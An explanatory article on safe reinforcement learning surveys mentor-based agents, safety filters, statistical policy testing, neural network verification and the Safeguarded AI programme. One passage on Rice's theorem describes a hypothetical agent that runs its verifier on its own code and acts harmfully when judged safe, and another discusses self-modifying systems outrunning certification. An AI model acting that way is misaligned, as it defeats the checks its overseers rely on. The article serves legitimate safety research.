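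Cohen and Hutter (2020) also combined a mentor with hypotheses about the environment. According to Plaut and colleagues, reward guarantees in this line of work compare the agent with a reference policy only from the situations the agent has already reached. An agent that has pulled the fatal lever can therefore still meet the guarantee, because the reference policy could do no better from that point.

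Agents in the real world rarely meet the same situation twice, so they have to apply advice from similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They measure how far the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's.

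Even with a perfect mentor, this assumption isn't enough. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 80,000. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%.

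The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It estimates the mentor's policy and follows the estimate only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with traps and no resets. Over *T* steps, the bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

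| Measurements (*n*) | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and how to do this remains a major open problem.

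If the agent has a mentor, the user doesn't have to know the environment, but the mentor does. The guarantee is only that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor. Their bounds also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A doctor watching a surgical robot may answer in time, but a backup driver who has looked away from the road may not.

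## How good a model of the environment does a safety filter need?

A safety filter, or shield, is software that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones without waiting for a mentor. It identifies unsafe actions using a model of the environment, which describes what each action can lead to. Somebody has to supply that model, and how detailed and accurate it must be depends on the guarantee the user wants.

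### Building a filter for a small grid

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards the edge of a loading platform. Its state is its speed, from 0 to 3 squares per step, and the number of free squares between it and the edge. At each step the agent raises the speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and the robot then moves forward at the new speed. It falls if it moves more squares than are free.

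The designer first marks the states to avoid, here any position over the edge. The software then looks for states in which every available action leads to a marked state, marks those, and repeats the search until it finds no more. At speed 3 with one free square, even braking to speed 2 carries the robot over the edge, so the first round marks this state. At speed 3 with two free squares, braking to speed 2 leaves the robot at the edge, moving too fast to stop. The first round already marked that state, so the second round marks this one. A third round finds no new states.

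| Speed | 0 free squares | 1 free square | 2 free squares | 3 free squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Marked in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Marked in round 1 | Marked in round 1 | Marked in round 2 | Safe |

The filter blocks every action that leads to a marked state. For example, it stops a robot at speed 2 with five free squares ahead from speeding up, because the robot would then be at speed 3 with two free squares left. It wouldn't fall until two steps later, but no action could prevent the fall.

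*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning. It describes the calculation as a game against the environment, in which the filter must keep the agent safe under every outcome the model allows. Users state their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that extend over time. One of the paper's examples is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. For a rule like this, the filter also tracks how long the valve has been open. The filter can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

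The model can be much coarser than the real environment. The platform filter's model doesn't need to include the robot's cargo, route or rewards. But the model has to be conservative, meaning anything that can happen in reality must also be possible in the model. If the robot sometimes slides an extra square on a wet floor but the model omits this, the robot can fall even though the filter approved every action.

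### Why the filter works for any policy

The robot starts in an unmarked state. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another unmarked state. The robot therefore never falls, whichever allowed actions it takes. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so it holds equally for a well-trained network, a random policy and a policy that keeps trying to drive off the edge.

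If the safety filter's model of the environment is right, the user doesn't need to know what each candidate policy does or how the algorithm chooses among them, which are two of the three kinds of knowledge that Philip Thomas and colleagues listed. Safety then depends on the third, knowledge of the environment.

Control engineers build filters for machines that move continuously, where no one can list every state. One tool is a control barrier function, a formula that scores how far each state is from danger. The filter blocks any action that would lower the score too quickly. Another tool is Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which calculates the set of states from which the machine can no longer avoid danger. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a state. With ten grid points per measurement, three measurements need 1,000 points and eleven need 100 billion.

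A less demanding method is to switch to a trusted backup controller. The designer supplies a simple controller and a region in which it can keep the machine indefinitely. Before each action, the software predicts whether the machine would return to that region without violating the constraint if the backup controller took over after the action. If so, the software allows the action. Only the backup controller needs verifying, which is easier because it can be a short formula. However, a poor backup controller makes the filter intervene too early. If the platform robot's backup brakes gently, the filter will slow the robot long before hard braking would be necessary.

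### From exact probabilities to samples

Now suppose that each time the robot tries to slow down, there is a 10% chance that its brakes fail and its speed stays the same. A filter that must rule out every fall then has to keep the robot standing still, because the brakes could keep failing until it reached the edge.

A user who accepts some risk can let the robot move, but the filter then needs probabilities. At speed 1 with one free square, the robot falls only if the brakes fail twice in a row, which has a 1% chance of happening. With two free squares the risk is 0.1%, and with none it is 10%. If the user's risk limit is 2%, the filter can let the robot roll forward at speed 1 as long as at least one free square remains.

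Filters differ in how much of this knowledge somebody has to supply:

| What somebody must know | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | The risk stays within the limit from the first step | None |
| Which outcomes are possible | No violations at all, if the filter can find a safe action | None |
| Which outcomes are possible, plus samples | The risk stays within the limit, with a stated confidence | Many trials of every action in every state |
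| The lowest probability that any possible outcome can have, plus samples | The same | Enough extra trials to rule out unseen outcomes |
| How smooth the environment is, a backup controller and samples | The same, if the model's error estimates are right | Often less, because each sample also says something about similar states |

Even a filter with exact probabilities must account for small risks adding up over many steps. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Each action divides the remaining budget among the states it might lead to. They prove that every policy that keeps to the budget is safe and that, under mild conditions, the filter excludes almost no safe policy that would earn more reward than those it allows.

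In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a simpler rule that sets a separate risk limit for each step. Dividing a 1% risk evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% per step, and they acknowledge that an even split is usually too cautious. Yet when both methods were given the exact probabilities, theirs scored higher than an earlier budget method in all four test environments, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world called ColourBombV2. They attribute this to the budget method's larger set of choices, which makes a good policy harder to find.

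### Why an estimate is not enough

Most users don't know the exact probabilities, but they may be able to estimate them from records of what happened. Treating those estimates as exact can make the filter unsafe. Suppose the platform robot's braking attempts fail 10% of the time, and it has logged ten of them. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten failed. The estimated failure rate is then zero, so the filter lets the robot roll right up to the edge, where the real risk is 10%, five times the user's limit.

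Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate an interval that probably contains the true value, and build the filter for the worst value in it. If 10 out of 100 braking attempts failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. With one free square, the worst-case risk is 17.6% squared, or 3.1%, which is over the 2% limit, so the robot must keep two squares free. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts failed, the upper end of the interval is 12.0% and the worst-case risk is 1.4%, so one free square is enough. The filter meets the limit in both cases if the interval contains the true rate, but the extra data makes it less restrictive.

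Samples alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. A robot that has never slid on the platform may still slide once in a million steps. The designer therefore has to know in advance either which outcomes are possible or the lowest probability a possible outcome can have. If that minimum is 5%, then 59 trials without a slide are enough to rule out sliding with 95% confidence. If the minimum is 0.1%, about 3,000 are needed.

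The designer needs this confidence for the whole environment, so the accepted 5% chance of error has to be divided among all the possible transitions. With 400 states and four actions, there are up to 640,000 of them. This raises the number of trials from 59 to about 320 for each action in each state, or roughly half a million trials in total.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their filters in two versions of each of three simulated environments, including a grid world and the video game Pacman. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and used an overall confidence of 95%. Their filters met the safety limit whether the researchers supplied the list of possible outcomes or only the minimum probability. Filters built on plain estimates often broke the limit with small and moderate samples, although the agents often earned high rewards. With too little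 data, the interval method sometimes could not produce a filter, because no policy could meet the limit in the worst case.

These results agree with the theory but are weak evidence about very strict limits. Each safety measurement averaged three training runs with 15 test episodes each, for a total of 45. A policy that is safe in 96% of episodes would complete 45 episodes without a violation about 16% of the time.

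The method also requires someone to try every action in every state, including speeding up near the edge. The researchers did this in a simulator, but a user without an accurate one would have to collect the samples in the real environment with no filter.

Goodall and Belardinelli also have a version that estimates the probabilities, and their theorem shows how demanding a proof can be. The number of visits required for each action in each state grows as

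(*H* / ε)² × *S* × ln(*AS* / δ)

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is how many steps ahead the filter looks, ε is the tolerated error in its risk estimate, and δ is the chance that a check goes wrong. With 400 states, four actions, *H* = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about four billion visits, assuming the constant omitted from the theorem is 1. The paper's experiments used far simpler checks on the result, and the filters still met the required safety level in almost all the small environments. The exceptions were mainly in the larger ones.

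A third version uses no model and learns the risk of each action directly from experience. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite experience, so it doesn't protect the agent at the start.

### Filters that improve as the agent learns

Without a simulator, an agent can start with a cautious filter and relax it as data come in. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) compares this to a trainee helicopter pilot who first lifts off slightly and lands at once, then hovers a little longer each time.

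Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in five simulated environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the software updates its estimates of these probabilities and builds a new filter. The filter allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the filter allows those whose estimated probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

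This fallback keeps the agent moving when data are scarce, but it removes the guarantee of the 5% limit. The agent also ignores the filter on 5% of steps and takes a random action. The researchers added these random actions because the filter cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from an untried one. Without them, agents in two of the environments settled for the first acceptable route and missed better ones.

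In a task in which one aircraft has to avoid another, Brorholt and colleagues found that a filter that assumes the best was safer than one that assumes the worst. With their standard cautious filter, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of flights. To see why caution can backfire, suppose one route has a known risk of 8% to 10%, and a little-used one has a true risk of 2% but an estimated range of 0% to 60%. A cautious filter blocks the second route, so the agent never collects the data that would show it is safer. An optimistic filter lets the agent try it.

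How far the filter looked ahead mattered even more. In an environment called crossroads, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger appeared late. When the filter looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. At 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and no runs were unsafe. In another environment, where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

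Someone therefore has to know how long a mistake can take to cause harm, much as the penalty formula of Thomas, Luo and Ma needed a car's braking time. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that this time has an upper limit. They suggest setting the limit from knowledge of the environment or raising it until the filter is safe enough, but the second method may allow violations along the way.

### Smooth environments and learned models

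A list of states and transitions is impractical for a machine with continuous measurements, such as position and speed. If the environment is smooth, each sample carries information about similar situations. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses this information to predict what an action will do, with a margin of error that grows with distance from past data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines this model with a backup controller. Before each action, the software predicts the machine's path under the backup controller and draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state to cover the likely errors. The agent may act only if every ellipsoid contains no unsafe states and the last one lies inside the region where the backup controller can keep the machine.

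The designer must supply the backup controller, that region, the amount of sensor noise, and a limit on outside disturbances. Finding the region already takes some knowledge of how the machine behaves. The proof also assumes that the margins of error are right and that errors still roughly follow a bell curve as they accumulate.

By the end of training, this method had a measured safety probability of 100% in all ten test tasks, averaged over five runs. In seven of them it also earned at least as much reward as any other method with perfect measured safety. Violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data for its margins to be reliable. The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who can do the early training in a simulator or survive some failures.

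Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot described by eleven measurements, was the hardest of the ten tasks. The filter intervened at every step, so the backup controller controlled the robot throughout and the learned policy was never used. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but hardly any for moving forward. The theory also guaranteed only a 90% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, because a risk of 0.01% per step can add up to 10%.

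Neural networks can model more complicated environments, but nobody has proved that their margins of error are right, as in the race car experiments. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network to model the video game Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue divers without running out of oxygen. Violations were rare, but the safety guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

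Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, avoid assumptions about the network by measuring its errors. Their method checks a finished policy in advance rather than filtering its actions. The network predicts the path from a given starting point, and 1,000 calibration runs show how far real paths stray from such predictions. The researchers then draw a region around each predicted path, wide enough to contain the real path in 90% of runs. They repeat this for 2,000 new starting points and count how many of the regions avoid every unsafe state. Their theorem says that

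probability of a safe run ≥ (*v* − √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where *v* is the share of regions that avoid danger, *N* is the number of starting points, and α is the 10% of runs that the regions may miss. With δ at 5%, the result cannot exceed 83%, even if all 2,000 regions avoid danger. The formula also assumes that the regions are equally reliable for every starting point, whereas standard conformal calibration only ensures that they are reliable on average. Subtracting α from the first factor, instead of multiplying by 1 − α, would avoid this assumption and give a slightly lower figure.

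The method verified a high probability of safety over at least 50 steps of balancing a pole on a moving cart, while none of the comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. For a finished policy, however, counting violations can give a stronger result. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs contained a violation, the violation rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The model is more useful during training because it shows how close each predicted path comes to danger, which Ma and colleagues use to improve the policy.

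### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general, using three components to give a system a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The platform filter has simple versions of all three: the grid, the rule against falling and the search for marked states.

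It is doubtful whether anyone can write an adequate world model for an agent that acts among people. Each method above starts with states or measurements that somebody chose. Even the "unknown" environments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues come with a complete list of states. If the list for the platform doesn't include a child standing in the robot's way, no number of samples will add one. The designer could allow for anything a person might do, but a model that broad may leave the filter with no useful action to approve, as happened when the brakes could fail without limit.

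Checking the model is also difficult. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a model's accurate predictions do not show that the system using it is safe. Errors can also enter through the system's sensors, memory, planning or execution, and through later updates. A model that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong about the rare events that matter.

The filter is independent of the policy only as long as its model is right everywhere the policy takes the agent. Suppose the platform model is wrong about a single square, where the floor is slippery. An agent that moves at random might rarely cross that square at a dangerous speed, but one that maximises reward might do so on every run if the square is part of a shortcut.

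*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model need not be complete, but should cover every effect relevant to safety. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. This is a good answer for the platform, where a model of speed, distance and brakes may be enough. It is less convincing for a rule such as "do not harm a human", because almost anything an agent does could turn out to be relevant.

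Another approach is to learn the model and measure its errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified, symbolic version that software can analyse formally. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error that simplification introduces. But these measurements come from situations the agent has met, so they are less informative about new ones.

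Software can also check whether new observations are consistent with the model and alert people to anomalies, as Ammann proposes in *Safeguarded AI*. On the platform, a robot that slides further than the model allows could stop and call for help. But this works only if the software detects the mismatch before any harm occurs and the robot can still stop safely.

Ammann directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme set out to put these ideas into practice. Its original plan, published in early 2024 when Dalrymple led it, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

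In late 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow and moved £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said that a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it would have developed were likely to arrive soon anyway. In an updated plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

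Neither reason shows whether adequate world models are possible, but the choice of first application suggests where they are most practical. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where much of the environment is code that software can read and analyse directly. It also plans to fund work on physical systems such as energy grids, where engineers already have detailed models.

Ammann expects AI agents to take over much of the writing of models and finding of proofs. A small, trusted program can check a finished proof, so people won't need to trust the AI that found it. But a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions, and Ammann argues that people will have to understand and audit both. For the platform robot, someone would still have to notice that the floor can get wet.

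## Must the user know what each candidate policy does?

A safety filter with a correct model keeps the agent safe whatever its policy is, so nobody has to study the policy. But a user who wants to forbid unsafe policies before training has to know which ones are unsafe. This is hopeless for a neural network, because even one with only 100 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10^100 possible settings. Most methods fall in between, because somebody checks only the policy that the algorithm returns.

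| Method | What somebody must find out about the policies |
|---|---|
| Forbidding unsafe policies before training | Whether each allowed policy is safe |
| Setting a penalty by hand | How much harm and reward the candidates would bring |
| Seldonian safety test | How the chosen policy scores on held-out data |
| Formal verification | The weights of the chosen policy |
| Capping against a reference policy | The probability of each action under both policies |
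| Safety filter | Nothing |

Thomas and colleagues are describing the first two rows when they say that the user must know what every candidate policy does. Checking a single policy takes much less work, though it is easy to get wrong.

### Counting clean runs

The simplest check is to run the policy many times and count the failures. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A user who has seen no failures in *n* runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

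This calculation gives the earlier figures of 59 clean trials for a 5% limit and about 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. A limit of one failure in a million requires three million clean runs, which would take nearly six years at one run per minute. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

As in a Seldonian safety test, the test runs must resemble those in actual use, and the tester must choose the policy before seeing the results.

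### Choosing among candidates

Unsafe policies can pass by luck when a developer tests many of them. For example, a test meant to certify a failure rate below 5% might require 59 runs without a failure. A policy that fails in 6% of runs has a 2.6% chance of passing, so if a developer tests 100 such policies, an average of 2.6 will pass.

The standard correction, which the insulin algorithm used, is to divide the error probability, δ, among the tests. With 100 candidates and an overall δ of 5%, each test may have an error probability of only 0.05%. The number of clean runs required is then about

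ln(*k* / δ) / limit

where *k* is the number of candidates. For a limit of 5%, it rises from 59 to 149, and the chance that any of the 6% policies passes falls from 93% to about 1%, if the tests are independent. For a limit of 0.1%, it rises from about 3,000 to about 7,600.

The number of clean runs needed per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates. At the 0.1% limit, a million candidates would need about 16,800 each. But if every candidate needs its own runs, testing even 100 of them takes 760,000 runs in total. Choosing a policy on one set of data and testing only that policy on 3,000 fresh runs usually takes fewer. A Seldonian algorithm splits its data for this purpose.

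If the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up, the runner-up counts as a second candidate. So a user who buys a policy with 3,000 clean runs also needs to know how many other policies the developer tested and discarded, which the user can't learn from the policy itself.

### Searching for the risky situations

Counting failures shows how often a policy fails, but not in which situations. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use test runs to look for the situations where a policy is least reliable, then train it further on them.

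One method trains a policy in a simulator, records 1,000 runs and labels each as safe or unsafe. A second network compresses every image the agent saw into a short list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers. In this compressed space, the software draws a strict and a lenient boundary around the situations that seem safe. Situations between the two boundaries are doubtful, so the software finds starting points that led to them, and the agent trains again from there.

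The researchers then calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run violates the constraint, with δ at 0.1%:

| Simulated task | After first training | After ordinary further training | After targeted further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
| CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

The targeted training clearly helped. The guarantee adds less, since counting violations would give a similar range. If 120 of 1,000 runs contained a violation, the true rate would lie between roughly 9% and 15%, at the same confidence for each bound.

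The formula Prashant and Easwaran use for their bounds also looks too optimistic. For a boundary with two adjustable numbers and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives a limit of 0.47%, while the theorem they derive it from gives 0.92%. They also assume that the recorded runs represent the runs in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but a user with a real robot may find it the hardest one to meet.

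### Proving what a network will do

Sampling can miss a rare failure. Formal verification avoids this by analysing the network's weights and proving a statement about every input in a range. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes verifying a single decision from verifying a whole run.

To verify a single decision, someone specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier then looks for one of those inputs that produces a forbidden output. It needs no model of the environment, because the property it checks concerns only the network.

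Suppose a small network sets a robot's speed from one measurement, *x*, the robot's distance in metres to the right of a corridor's centre line. The rule is that the speed must never exceed 1.5 metres per second when *x* is between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden units:

speed = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

The verifier first calculates that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the rule. It then splits the inputs at zero. The first unit is 0 when *x* is negative and the second is 0 when *x* is positive, so the speed is at most 1 in both cases. This proves the rule for all of the infinitely many positions.

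Each unit that can be either on or off within the range may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The general problem is NP-hard, and Marzari and colleagues note that mapping every input on which a policy fails is harder still. In one collision-avoidance task, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds, which may be enough for a designer to see where to retrain.

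Typical problems are much easier than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The main track had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

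The largest figure can be misleading, because how hard a proof is depends on the statement being proved as well as on the network. For an image classifier, the usual question is whether any tiny change to one picture can change the label. In one group of problems in the competition, the task was instead to determine whether a safety certificate for a controlled machine holds in every state within set bounds. The networks in that group had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the machines had two to six measurements.

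The architecture matters too. One group contained transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the designers had cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open problem, partly because their behaviour depends on a history of variable length.

A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. A new, unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, an established tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

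### From one decision to a whole run

A policy can make every decision as specified and still cause an accident. Suppose a verifier proves that the robot on the loading platform always brakes when it has two or fewer free squares ahead. If the robot reaches that point at speed 3, it still falls, because it brakes too late.

To prove that a whole run is safe, the verifier needs a model of how each action changes the situation. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates a region that contains every state the agent could reach in one step, and repeats this for each later step. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that many steps. The regions have to be slightly too large to be sure of covering everything, and the excess tends to grow with each step. After enough steps, a region may contain an unsafe state that the agent could never reach.

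In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this growth by analysing the network and the environment together over many steps. They tested their method on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with controllers of 50 to 512 hidden units and runs of 10 to 50 steps. It certified six of the eight policies that appeared to meet their requirements, but could not settle the other two, which controlled a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Their method handled ten of the 12 problems, while the best existing tool in their comparison handled eight.

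In one of the problems, a car follows another that brakes suddenly. The method took half a second to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The proof covers starting gaps of 79 to 100 metres and a narrow range of speeds. It also assumes a particular drag coefficient and a fixed braking command for the car in front, so it no longer applies if that car brakes harder.

In another problem, the controller had 500 hidden units, but only seven could switch between on and off in the first pass over the run. Most of the difficulty came from the equations of motion rather than the network.

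Cameras make the problem much harder. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system that works from images. They used a second network to generate the image for each distance to the obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. The new method reduced that number to 2,752. Even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

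Designers can make verification easier by planning for it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that won the competition, describes how to train a controller together with a certificate of its safety. When the verifier finds a state in which the certificate fails, the designer uses that state for further training and runs the verifier again.

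To verify a whole run, the user therefore needs to know the environment rather than the policy, much as with a safety filter. Unlike the filter, verification needs a new proof whenever the policy changes, but it lets the agent run without interruption.

### Does Rice's theorem make verification impossible?

Some researchers argue that nobody can build a general verifier for AI systems, however good the tools become. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what a program computes, such as "never gives a harmful answer", that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

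*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive version of the argument. Suppose a verifier were right about every program. An adversary could then write an agent that runs the verifier on the agent's own code, does something harmful if the answer is "safe", and behaves well if the answer is "unsafe". The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

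The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives a correct yes or no, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer. It also does not prevent people from establishing the facts about a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out.

The adversary's trick also requires an agent that can run the verifier inside itself. An ordinary feedforward network cannot do this, because it performs a fixed number of calculations and stops. If its input has *L* bits, somebody could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. Five 32-bit measurements allow about 10^48 inputs, which is too many to check one by one in practice. Verifiers reduce the computation by checking whole ranges of inputs at once, as in the corridor example.

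A language model running in a loop as an agent is a harder case because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, which makes the system's properties decidable again, though checking them may still take a lot of computation. They conclude that designers should build systems from parts and operations already proved to have the desired property, instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards. Their simplest design is a kind of safety filter that checks every output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining which outputs are bad.

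Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this does not help with a generally intelligent system that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system is decidable, although checking it may take an impractical amount of computation. The objection is that a certificate for the current system doesn't cover its later versions, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change.

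This is a fair objection to certifying a system once and then letting it change freely. But the designer can require each new version to pass a check before it runs, and reject any version for which the check is inconclusive. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, and some useful changes would be lost. The theorem does not establish how large that loss would be, which is an empirical question. For an insulin calculator whose settings stay fixed between checks, the loss may be negligible.

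### Equal scores, different behaviour

A user who can't know what every candidate does also can't assume that candidates with the same test score behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such candidates often behave differently. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

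In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated pictures.

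The classifiers also differed on ordinary pictures. Two of them typically disagreed on 16% of the standard test images, even though they made almost the same number of mistakes overall.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models that detect eye disease in diabetic patients. The models' results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could have received a better or worse model depending on the arbitrary random seed used in training.

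A safety test on held-out runs is still valid, but only for the exact set of weights and the conditions tested. If the developer retrains the network with a new seed, the user has a different policy and needs a new test, even if the data, the code and the average score have not changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters in use, since a good average score does not ensure that behaviour.

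*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

Formal verification does not remove the problem. A verifier can try to prove, for each image in a test set, that no small change to the image will alter the network's label, and a developer can then pick the seed with the most proofs. Each proof is valid, but the share of images with a proof is still a statistic from a sample. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares these shares on two separate test sets. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets was always at least 96.6%, so the best seeds stayed the best. For networks trained on the Mars Frost data set, the correlation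 fell as low as 31.1%, and a seed that looked best on the first set could easily be mediocre on the second.

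## Must the user know how the agent learns?

A safety test measures only how a policy performs on held-out data. The user can therefore ignore the learning algorithm if the policy stays fixed after the test.

But many agents keep learning. An insulin calculator that adjusts itself every month has a new policy each time, and the previous month's safety test and formal proof don't cover it.

A safety filter can still work when the agent's policy changes, because it checks each action separately. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent using any learning algorithm never leaves the safe states if it starts in one, the transition probabilities stay the same, and the filter blocks every action that could lead out.

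### Errors over repeated updates

Suppose the insulin calculator's supplier tests each monthly update with an error probability, δ, of 5%. If errors are independent and occur at the full 5% rate, the chance of at least one bad policy in 20 updates is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. On average, the patient would spend one month in 20 with a bad policy.

The supplier can hold the total to 5% by using the same correction as for many candidates and testing each update at 0.25%. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of their individual chances. With a limit of 5% on violations, each update then needs 117 clean runs instead of 59.

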